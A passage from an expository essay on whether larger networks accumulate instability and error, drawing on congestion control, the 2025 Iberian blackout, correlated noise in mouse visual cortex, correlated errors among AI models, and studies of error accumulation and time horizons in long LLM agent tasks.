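Paganini and colleagues proved that the network is then stable if α is below π/2, the same limit as in the simple loop. In a simulation, they raised the number of senders on one link from 32 to 512 in four steps, with round-trip times of 40 to 200 ms. Apart from start-up, the link stayed close to its target of 95% use, and queues were almost always short.

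To stay stable at any size, the scheme makes senders with longer round trips adjust more slowly, so a sender with a 200 ms round trip adjusts five times more slowly than one with a 40 ms round trip. The simplest version of the scheme also restricts how senders can divide up the capacity, and removing that restriction requires a known upper limit on round-trip times. The proof covers only small disturbances around a steady state, so it doesn't guarantee that the network will settle after a large shock.

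### The Iberian blackout

Large feedback systems can still fail badly. On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), prepared for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, describes this as the most severe blackout on the European grid in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

Generators in distant regions affect one another through the lines between them, which makes power swing back and forth. Using a two-generator model in *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*, Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues (2026) found that longer lines make these swings slower and more persistent. About 61% of a swing remains after one cycle with 50 km lines, compared with about 93% with 150 km lines. In the western United States in 1996, after several lines had failed, a swing grew from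 about 25 to 1,600 megawatts in about seventy seconds, an average of about 27% per cycle, and caused a blackout.

Extra lines between the same regions usually weaken the swings. In the four-generator version of the model, increasing the number of parallel lines from two to six raised the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly swings fade, from 4.4% to 7.0%. Adding connections made this network more stable, the opposite of what happened in Gardner's random systems.

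When swings appeared in Spain about half an hour before the blackout, operators connected 11 more lines and reduced exports to France. The swings died away, but the lines now carried less power, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. Many generators were holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Some of them disconnected automatically when the voltage got too high. They then stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes this loop as fast positive feedback.

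The feedback loops that should have held the voltage steady were too weak or too slow. Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage, and some conventional plants gave less support than the rules required. Operators could also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but only by hand. About 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest. The first of the three major losses of generation came at 12:32:57, and by 12:33:21 Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

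The blackout gives some support to premise 4. Large grids are prone to slow swings between regions, and countering these swings reduced the grid's margin against another kind of instability. But the runaway voltage was largely a local problem, and ENTSO-E reports no resulting disturbance elsewhere in the European grid except in a small area of southern France. The panel blamed a combination of factors and found that the solutions, including faster voltage control, are already technically feasible.

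Size therefore limits particular control schemes, and a different scheme can change or remove the limit. But no scheme can correct for an unexpected disturbance before a signal about it reaches the controller. If a larger brain has longer internal delays, it may react more slowly or less accurately to sudden events, but it won't necessarily be worse at problems that leave time to think.

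## Whether noise averages out as units are added

According to premise 3, noise and errors accumulate as a network grows. Whether they do depends partly on where the new units are added. In a chain, each unit can pass its errors on to the next. Units that work in parallel all respond to the same signal, so a later stage can average their outputs, which usually reduces noise.

### The variance of an average

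Suppose N units respond to the same quantity, and each adds noise with variance σ². If the noise is independent, the average of their outputs has variance σ²/N, so averaging a hundred units cuts the typical error to a tenth of a single unit's.

Now suppose that the noise in any two units has a correlation of ρ. Each unit's noise then behaves like the sum of a private part, with variance (1−ρ)σ², and a part common to all the units, with variance ρσ². Averaging divides the variance of the private part by N but leaves the common part as it was, which gives a total of

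σ²[(1−ρ)/N + ρ]

However large N becomes, the variance never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.1, this lower limit is 0.1σ², which is the variance of an average over ten independent units. The table shows how many independent units would give the same variance as N correlated ones.

| Units | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 |
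| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 |

If the noise in each pair of units has a correlation of even 0.001, averaging a million units reduces noise only about as much as averaging a thousand independent ones. An experimenter would need roughly four million repeated measurements to detect a correlation that small in a single pair of neurons.

The variance of the average still never rises as units are added, so correlated noise in parallel units doesn't accumulate with size, contrary to premise 3. It only makes additional units useless for that task.

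### Two neurons

In 1994, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome argued that correlated noise limits how much a monkey's brain gains by pooling signals from neurons in its visual cortex. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, point out that real neurons differ more in what they respond to than the neurons in this theory do, so the information they carry might grow without limit as neurons are added, even if their noise is correlated.

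An example with two neurons shows why. Suppose a small change in a stimulus raises the average response of neuron A by 1. Both neurons have noise with a variance of 1, and the correlation between their noise is 0.5. A later stage can combine their outputs in a weighted sum, using any positive or negative weights. The information available to that stage is the squared change in the sum divided by the variance of the sum's noise, with the weights chosen to maximize this ratio. Neuron A alone provides 1 unit of information.

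| Change in neuron B's response | Best combination | Information if noise is independent | Information if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | A + B | 2 | 1.33 |
| +0.5 | A alone (if correlated) | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0 | A − B/2 (if correlated) | 1 | 1.33 |
| −1 | A − B | 2 | 4 |

When both neurons respond in the same way, adding their outputs also adds their shared noise. When they respond in opposite ways, subtracting one output from the other cancels much of the noise and keeps the signal, so the correlation doubles the information. Neuron B can help even if it doesn't respond to the stimulus, because subtracting half its output from neuron A's removes some of A's noise.

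When noise raises neuron A's output by 1, it raises neuron B's by 0.5 on average. If a change in the stimulus that raises A's output by 1 also raises B's by 0.5, B is useless, because no comparison of the two neurons can separate the noise from the signal.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, concluded that only noise of this kind can limit the information in a large population. Suppose an error in the eye makes a moving pattern seem to drift in a direction 1° away from the true one. Every neuron downstream responds as if the direction really were 1° different, and they all agree with one another. If errors like this have a variance of ε, the best possible estimate of the direction has a variance of

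1/I₀ + ε

where I₀ is the information the neurons would provide without the shared error. More neurons can increase I₀ but can't reduce ε, so the total information never exceeds 1/ε.

The original proof covered only certain patterns of noise. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) extended it to any fixed population in which information rises towards a ceiling as researchers sample more of its neurons.

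These results apply to a reader that gives every neuron the best possible weight. If a brain area simply averaged its inputs, other shared noise could also keep its error from falling below some level. The harmful noise is also hard to find because, according to Moreno-Bote and colleagues, it is probably very small and masked by harmless correlations.

### Recordings from mouse visual cortex

Researchers can look for a ceiling by recording many neurons at once and checking whether information levels off. Kafashan and colleagues used two-photon calcium imaging, which detects light from active neurons, to record 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of four mice. The mice watched faint stripes drifting in eight directions. The team calculated how well a weighted sum of the neurons' responses could distinguish one direction from another.

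On average, each added neuron contributed less information than the one before. The team then shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which removes the correlations between neurons but leaves each neuron's own responses intact. In the shuffled data, information grew in proportion to the number of neurons, so correlated noise had caused the shortfall.

To estimate the ceiling, they fitted the formula

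I(N) = 1/(1/(cN) + 1/I∞)

where c is the information per neuron in a small population and I∞ is the ceiling. This curve fitted better than a straight line in almost every comparison. It implied that tens of thousands of neurons would provide 95% of the maximum information, out of the hundreds of thousands in the area. In the formula, reaching 95% of the ceiling takes 19 times as many neurons as reaching 50%.

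The ceiling could change with the stimulus. In further experiments, the team raised the contrast of the stripes from 10% to 25%. This clearly increased the information in the recorded neurons in four sessions, and the estimated ceiling also rose in three of those.

Rumyantsev and colleagues (2020) found signs that information levels off at about 800 to 1,300 neurons, within the range they could record. They built a microscope with 16 laser beams and recorded about 8,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex and neighbouring areas of five mice, which were shown stripes tilted 30° one way or the other. The largest shared fluctuation in the neurons' activity didn't limit information about the stripes, because it didn't resemble a change in them. The fluctuations that did limit information were about ten times smaller.

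Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High-precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded up to 50,000 neurons in mice and found that the neurons' activity reliably distinguished orientations as little as 0.35° apart in the primary visual cortex and 0.37° apart in higher visual areas. They reported that the smallest difference mice can detect in behavioural tests is almost 100 times as large. Kafashan and colleagues cite behavioural thresholds from 6.6° to 30–40°, which would make the gap about 20-fold to 100-fold.

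### Why the recordings seem to conflict

Very fine discrimination is compatible with a ceiling, because the ceiling may be high. The teams also used different stimuli, and contrast alone can change the amount of information. Marius Pachitariu, a member of Stringer's team, suggested in an account published by the Janelia research campus that the earlier studies had recorded too few neurons.

Moosavi and colleagues think the statistical methods are also to blame. They reanalysed Stringer's recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons from each of five mice. They separated the noise into patterns of activity that fluctuate independently of one another, and wrote the information as

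I = Σ Sᵢ/λᵢ

where λᵢ is the variance of the noise in pattern i and Sᵢ is the squared size of the part of the signal that lies along that pattern. The total signal, ΣSᵢ, grows in proportion to the number of neurons. If it lay entirely along a few patterns whose noise grew just as fast, information would level off.

The largest noise patterns did grow that fast, and they overlapped with the signal. But enough of the signal lay along less noisy patterns that information kept growing. In one mouse it grew roughly as N^0.52, and the other four showed similar growth without a ceiling. At that rate, doubling the information takes almost four times as many neurons.

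Suppose a growing brain expands a population from 20,000 neurons to 200,000. If information scales with an exponent of 0.52, it rises 3.3-fold, which cuts the typical error by about 45%. If Kafashan's formula holds and 20,000 neurons already provide 95% of the maximum, the same growth increases information by only about 5%.

A curve with a ceiling can also fit a limited stretch of unlimited growth, so a good fit doesn't prove that the ceiling exists. When Moosavi and colleagues applied the method of Rumyantsev's team to simulated neurons whose information had no ceiling, the results appeared to show one. Their own conclusion depends on the power laws continuing far beyond the recorded populations, and the power laws can't continue forever. Kafashan and colleagues note that noise in the eye already limits the information that reaches the brain. Moosavi and colleagues accept this limit but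 leave it out of their theory. So their result shows no sign that noise correlations within the visual cortex limit its information, but the information arriving from the eye may still do so.

Le and Wei avoided extrapolation in *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes* by randomly dividing the recorded neurons into two halves. They estimated the stimulus from each half separately and checked whether the two estimates were wrong in the same direction on the same trials. Private noise can't produce these shared errors, so the covariance between the two halves' errors estimates the noise that adding neurons won't remove.

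For Stringer's recordings, the method gave a shared error of about 0.26°. Contrary to Moosavi and colleagues, this suggests there is a ceiling, but a much higher one than earlier work implied. The journal's reviewers praised the method but questioned whether harmless noise could also make the two halves err together when neurons or trials are few. One pointed out that the estimate seemed to rise to about 0.6° when Le and Wei used far fewer trials. Researchers still dispute whether there is a ceiling, but the newer analyses find that a large population carries much more information than the early recordings suggested.

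### Dimensions in recordings of a million neurons

In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide dynamics of up to 1 million neurons* (2024), Manley, Lu and colleagues recorded up to a million neurons across the cortex of mice and estimated the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of separate patterns needed to describe it. The dimensionality kept rising as they included more neurons. Sixteen dimensions related to behaviour accounted for half the variance, and the rest was spread over a growing number of patterns with no immediate link to behaviour.

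Alipasha Vaziri, whose laboratory developed the technique, suggests in Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* that earlier estimates may have been too low because researchers couldn't record enough neurons. But more dimensions don't necessarily mean more information about any one stimulus, because a new pattern might relate to something else, such as the animal's internal state. Dimensionality could therefore grow without limit while information about the tilt of some stripes levelled off.

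Researchers also disagree about whether dimensionality itself levels off, partly because they measure it differently. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* (2026) uses the participation ratio, which gives most weight to the largest fluctuations. If all neurons vary equally, this measure works out to

D = N/(1 + (N−1)r²)

where r² is the average squared correlation between neurons. The formula has the same form as the one for the number of independent units in an average, with r² in place of ρ. If r² stays at 0.01, D can't exceed 100 even in a population of a million. A measure that counts every reliable pattern, however small, can go on rising in the same population. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* also argues that dimensionality is bounded, and discusses how its methods differ from those of Manley and colleagues.

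### Errors that AI models share

Artificial networks have almost no internal noise to average out, but people often combine the answers of several AI models, for example by taking a vote. As with Wiener's three mechanisms, this works best if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using 349 models in one collection of test results and 71 in another. On a question with four options, two models that picked among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Many pairs agreed substantially. Two related models from Meta agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87% of theirs. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between these two models, but a match that close may mean there is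 an undisclosed one.

More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. This could mean that models become more alike as they improve. The correlation could also come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys, which cause every model that answers correctly to be marked wrong on the same questions. Such questions make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors. In either case, better models make fewer errors overall, so the correlation doesn't show that improving a single model is no longer worthwhile.

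Recent work suggests that combined AI models have the same problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper whose title begins *Nine judges, two effective votes*, about panels of AI models that grade other models' work. By the formula for the variance of an average, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones if the correlation between their errors is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent ones.

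Chen (2026), which it also cites, concerns a "co-failure ceiling" on combining 67 leading models. If every model gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right. Adding similar models does little to fix this, but adding one with different training data or access to new evidence might help.

The errors in these tests also differ from neural noise, which varies at random from trial to trial. A model that has learned something false may make the same mistake every time. Averaging its answers can't remove that mistake, but correcting its training can.

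### One judgement and intelligence

A ceiling on a sensory judgement limits how well any brain can make that judgement from the same input. If the eye has lost the difference between two angles, no amount of processing can recover it. The animal can raise the ceiling by getting better input, such as by moving closer or looking longer.

Adding neurons to a population that is already near its ceiling for one judgement may also improve others. In the recordings by Kafashan and colleagues, roughly the best 30% of neurons held 90% of the recorded information for telling one pair of directions apart, but the same neurons held only about 55% of the information for a neighbouring pair. A subset chosen to work well for all directions did no better than neurons chosen at random. Neurons that are redundant for one judgement can therefore be useful for another, and intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense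 depends on many judgements.

The gap between neural and behavioural precision is further evidence that this kind of noise doesn't limit mice's performance. If their visual cortex can distinguish angles at least 20 times as finely as the animals do in tests, reducing its noise would probably help them little. Stringer and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex doesn't contribute to the variability of mice's behaviour in such a task. The losses must occur later, as the brain turns visual information into a decision and an action, or come from imperfect learning of the task.

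Many intellectual problems depend even less on sensory precision. Someone checking a long proof can read every symbol clearly and still make a mistake in one of the steps.

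## Whether errors accumulate over long chains of steps

A proof fails if any one of its steps is wrong, and a plan with many steps can fail in the same way. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and nothing corrects the mistakes. The chance that all n steps succeed is

(1−ε)^n

which is Wiener's formula for telephone calls written in terms of failures. With ε at 0.1%, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about 37% of the time.

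| Failure rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A chain of about 0.69/ε steps has an even chance of success, so a chain ten times as long needs a failure rate per step ten times lower for the same chance. Under these assumptions, errors accumulate with the number of steps. But premise 3 is about growing networks, and a larger network doesn't necessarily take more steps, and may make fewer mistakes in each one.

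### LeCun's argument against language models

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a debate at New York University in March 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that writing this way dooms such models. If each token has a probability ε of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, he reasoned, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−ε)^n, and long answers are therefore almost always wrong.

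*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same simplified model and states its two assumptions: each step has the same, independent chance of failure, and mistakes are never corrected, so a single one ruins the task.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about correction. Suppose a model that has gone off track gets back on track with probability r at each step. Over a long chain, the chance that it is on track no longer falls to zero but settles at

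r/(r+ε)

With ε at 0.1%, this is 98% if r is 5% and 91% if r is only 1%, however long the chain. The navigator who occasionally sights land can correct accumulated errors in the same way. A language model can notice a slip in its reasoning and revise it before answering, so r is often well above zero, but r is zero for mistakes that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

### Coveney and Succi's argument from scaling laws

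Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, expect errors to accumulate for another reason. They start from scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) falls as developers add parameters, data or computing power. The loss falls as a small power of each. With an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous, cutting the error tenfold takes ten billion times the resources. The exponent for computing power is about 0.05, so the same reduction takes 10^20 times as much computing power.

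Coveney and Succi attribute these low exponents to the way a language model transforms signals. A network that turned every bell curve into another bell curve could learn very little, so a capable network must produce other distributions. In complex systems, these often have heavy tails, so very large deviations are much more common than in a bell curve. Heavy tails are hard to learn from samples, so large errors persist. Coveney and Succi think these errors can compound until they destroy the information in the output.

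The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a distribution has heavy tails because it isn't a bell curve. Coveney and Succi infer the tails from complex systems in general and don't measure them in a language model. They note that a common kind of unit suppresses negative signals and leaves positive ones unchanged, which protects against long tails. In their worked example, a heavy-tailed distribution requires 10,000 times as many samples as usual, but the calculation omits a fourth root that their definition includes, and with the root the figure is about seven times.

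The argument also uses loss as a measure of mistakes. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that it is an imperfect measure, because a slightly wrong prediction often has no consequences, especially in intermediate reasoning that the model can revise. They leave out models trained to reason at length before answering.

They distinguish diminishing returns from a true wall, where extra resources make accuracy worse. Their example of a wall is a computer estimating the slope of a curve from two nearby points. Moving the points closer together improves the estimate until rounding errors take over, at a spacing of about 0.001 in single precision. This limit is real, but using twice as many digits makes it about a thousand times smaller. They say that language models have not reached a wall and that an accumulation of errors can be avoided.

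### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In 1956, John von Neumann gave the classic answer to the problem of accumulating errors by proving that a machine made of unreliable parts can compute reliably if the parts' error rate is below a certain threshold and the machine has enough redundancy.

The simplest form of redundancy, which Wiener described, is a majority vote among three copies of a step. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.03% when p is 1%.

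Larger votes are much more reliable still. The next table assumes that the vote itself is always counted correctly.

| Copies of each step | Error rate per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% | under 0.01% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | over 99.9% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | over 99.9% | 99% |

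Five copies are enough for a 99% chance of finishing a thousand steps, and nine copies, fewer than twice as many, are enough for a million.

In a real machine the part that counts the votes can also fail. If it gives the wrong output with probability ε, and each copy is wrong with probability p, the error rate after the vote is

ε + (1−2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

Three such outputs can go into another vote, and so on through many layers. If ε is 1%, the error rate settles at 1.03%, and adding more layers doesn't raise it. If ε is 10%, it settles at about 15%. If ε exceeds one in six, the error rate drifts to 50%, which is no better than chance.

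Below the threshold, each vote amplifies a small advantage over a coin toss. When the error rate is close to 50%, the vote multiplies that advantage by 1.5(1−2ε), which is above 1 only if ε is below one in six. Toyoizumi's layers of neurons also preserve a bit through this kind of amplification.

In 1991, Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved that circuits of noisy three-input parts, with each part feeding only one other, can compute reliably if and only if each part's error rate is below one in six. Roland Dobrushin, Nicholas Pippenger and others studied how much redundancy a reliable circuit needs. A circuit of n perfect parts has a reliable equivalent with roughly n·log n imperfect ones, and some calculations need about that many. Going from a thousand parts to a million therefore doubles the redundancy per part. This redundancy rises with size, as premise 4 requires, but too slowly to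 cancel the gain from growing.

All of these results require failures to be at least partly independent.

### Language models carrying out a long plan

Sinha and colleagues tested how long language models can follow a plan without making a mistake. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any mistake came from executing the steps.

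The experiments used two families of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. A constant failure rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far above the rate on the first step, so accuracy must have fallen in later turns.

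Larger models sustained much longer chains of steps than smaller ones, and the benefit of size didn't seem to diminish. This counts against premise 3, because adding units made long chains more reliable. Larger models may do better because they contain redundant internal circuits whose errors partly cancel. But when the researchers tried to imitate this by having several runs of a model vote, it helped much less than using a larger model.

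To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. Very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no mistakes, but their accuracy dropped as the share of false totals rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Language models are trained to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

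Self-conditioning is a feedback loop. In a simple version, the failure rate at each step is ε + b·f, where f is the share of past steps that went wrong and b is the strength of the effect. The share of mistakes then settles at

ε/(1−b)

When ε is 1%, this is 2% if b is 0.5 and 10% if b is 0.9. The one-unit loop likewise multiplies a constant input by 1/(1−g). Greater size made the problem worse in these experiments, which is the clearest support for premise 3 in this work.

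However, the effect disappeared in models trained to reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. In their reasoning, these models didn't refer back to their previous answers. Removing the history from an ordinary model's input also helped, but telling it to check its own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers. With it, the longest sums that models got right at least 80% of the time were:

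| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If nothing corrected GPT-5's mistakes, it must have failed on about 0.01% of steps. The models tested date from 2025, and a pocket calculator would be more accurate than any of them on this task. The test shows that small improvements in accuracy at each step can greatly lengthen the chain a model completes, but the steps in real tasks are less uniform, and there is often more than one right way to proceed.

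### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied redundancy to a much longer chain. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The system, MAKER, divided the task into single moves and gave each to a separate agent. It sampled answers for every move until one answer led by three votes.

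Suppose an answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers happen to agree, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins a race to lead by k votes with probability

1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

If p is 99%, a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million per step and gives the system a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, as in the circuits of imperfect parts.

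MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, so most of the cost came from the initial votes. A few moves took many more rounds than the rest, which suggests that errors on them were correlated. The researchers reduced this problem by "red-flagging", or discarding answers that showed signs of confusion.

Voting on every step is far more effective than voting at the end. In a chain of 1,000 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of failure, one run succeeds 37% of the time. If three runs each finish the chain and at least two have to be right, the success rate drops to 31%. If the three copies vote after every step, it rises to 99.7%, because the other two can outvote a copy's mistake before later steps build on it. This difference may partly explain why voting helped so little in the experiments by Sinha and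 colleagues.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every move follows from a known rule, has one right answer and depends only on the current position of the disks. Someone writing a long report can't divide the work so neatly, and two good drafts may not have a single sentence in common.

### Time horizons and the half-life of an AI agent

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures more realistic chains of steps. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR typically runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results.

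Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, pointed out that a constant failure rate fits these results fairly well. If a model's horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is then

2^(−t/h)

so the horizon acts like the half-life of a radioactive atom. A model should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its horizon, and 99% of the time only on tasks about one-seventieth as long.

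In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success is

exp(−(t/λ)^k)

where λ sets the time scale and k sets how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. As Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. These values make a large difference on tasks far from the horizon:

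| Task length | Constant rate | AI agents, k = 0.6 | Humans, k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hundredth of the horizon | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| One-tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A falling failure rate would mean that errors accumulate more slowly than in LeCun's argument. But the average failure rate across tasks can also fall when the rate within each task is constant, if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its average success rate falls by 28% as task length goes from zero to one hour, but by only 7% from ten hours to eleven, because it almost never completes the harder tasks at that length.

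Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives a general proof that a curve with k below 1 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Tasks of the same length do differ greatly in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third.

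Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. In Zhao's model, requiring four runs in a row to succeed shortens the horizon by a factor of 4^(1/k), where k now describes how the failure rate changes within a task. With a constant rate, the factor would be 4. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found factors of 2.33 and 2.39, which correspond to a k of about 1.6. On that reading, the failure rate rises during a task, which is the opposite of Ord's conclusion.

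This estimate assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a task that lasts only an hour. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on two open reasoning models by giving them the same problem at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. The longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop, although for one model they added only 144 tokens. Long tasks can therefore be harder from the start, and anyone who looks only at final results may mistake this for a failure rate that rises during the task.

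Human time is also an imperfect measure of how many risky steps a task contains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length.

### How quickly horizons are growing

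At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the model.

METR has since added much longer tasks and published new results in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The length of the tasks they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

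The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

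If the failure rate were constant within tasks, a rise from five hours to forty would mean that failures had fallen from about 13% to 1.7% per hour of human work. This is hard to reconcile with Coveney and Succi's argument if loss is a good measure of mistakes. With an exponent of 0.1, an eightfold reduction in errors would take about a billion times the resources, far more than developers added in a year. The comparison suggests that low scaling exponents don't limit how long a chain AI systems can complete. It doesn't contradict Coveney and Succi's figures, because the newer models reason at length and they excluded such models.

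These gains come from better training, longer reasoning and tools as well as size, so they are weak evidence about the effect of size alone. But they show that chains of steps have become much longer without errors overwhelming them.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the models' error into bias, the part that is consistent across runs, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

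Suppose the right answer is 100, and a model's answers average 103 with a standard deviation of 4. The squared bias is 9 and the variance is 16, so the average squared error is 25 and the incoherence is 64%.

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and they conclude that greater size alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

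Larger models can be more incoherent without making more errors, because incoherence can rise when bias falls faster than variance. If a better model's answers averaged 101 with a standard deviation of 2, its squared error would be only 5, but its incoherence would be 80%.

Variance is also the part of the error that redundancy can reduce. Averaging 16 independent answers from the first model would cut its variance from 16 to 1 and leave its squared bias at 9. If failures on long tasks are mostly incoherent, repeated attempts should help whenever the system can compare results before acting on them, but not after it has taken an action such as sending an email or making a payment.

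### Shared and undetected errors

Voting among copies can't correct a mistake they all share, so even rare shared mistakes can ruin a long chain of steps. Suppose all the copies make the same mistake on one step in 100,000. A chain of a million steps then has less than a 0.01% chance of success, however many copies vote. For an even chance, the copies must share a mistake on fewer than about seven steps in ten million. Correlated errors between AI models are often far more common than that, so the longest chains need either copies that differ in some useful way or an independent source of evidence.

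A check that catches only some mistakes has a similar weakness. If it finds and corrects a fraction d of them, the failure rate per step falls from ε to ε(1−d). A check that catches 99% of mistakes therefore makes the manageable chain a hundred times as long. Repeating the same check adds nothing if it always misses the same 1%, but a second check that misses different mistakes could make the chain another hundred times as long.

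Such checks are easiest to build where a computer can test the result, for example by running a program or verifying a proof. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on METR's new tasks that require judgement. In one task, models designed tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

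AI companies' records of their own work provide similar evidence. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of internal tasks that models complete 80% of the time with estimates based on METR's measurements. The estimated length was 33 times the length recorded at OpenAI and 41 times the length recorded at Google. Mistakes that nobody notices in time could explain some of this gap, but work inside a company also involves unwritten knowledge and unclear goals, which can make even a short task hard for a model.

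## Stability and size in animal brains

An elephant's brain is about five million times as large as a honeybee's (Fox, 2011, *The Limits of Intelligence*, Scientific American), and both animals have to keep the feedback in their brains under control. Comparing animals could therefore show whether control is harder in larger brains. Experiments on single neurons suggest that brains are at risk of losing control.

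### What one extra spike does

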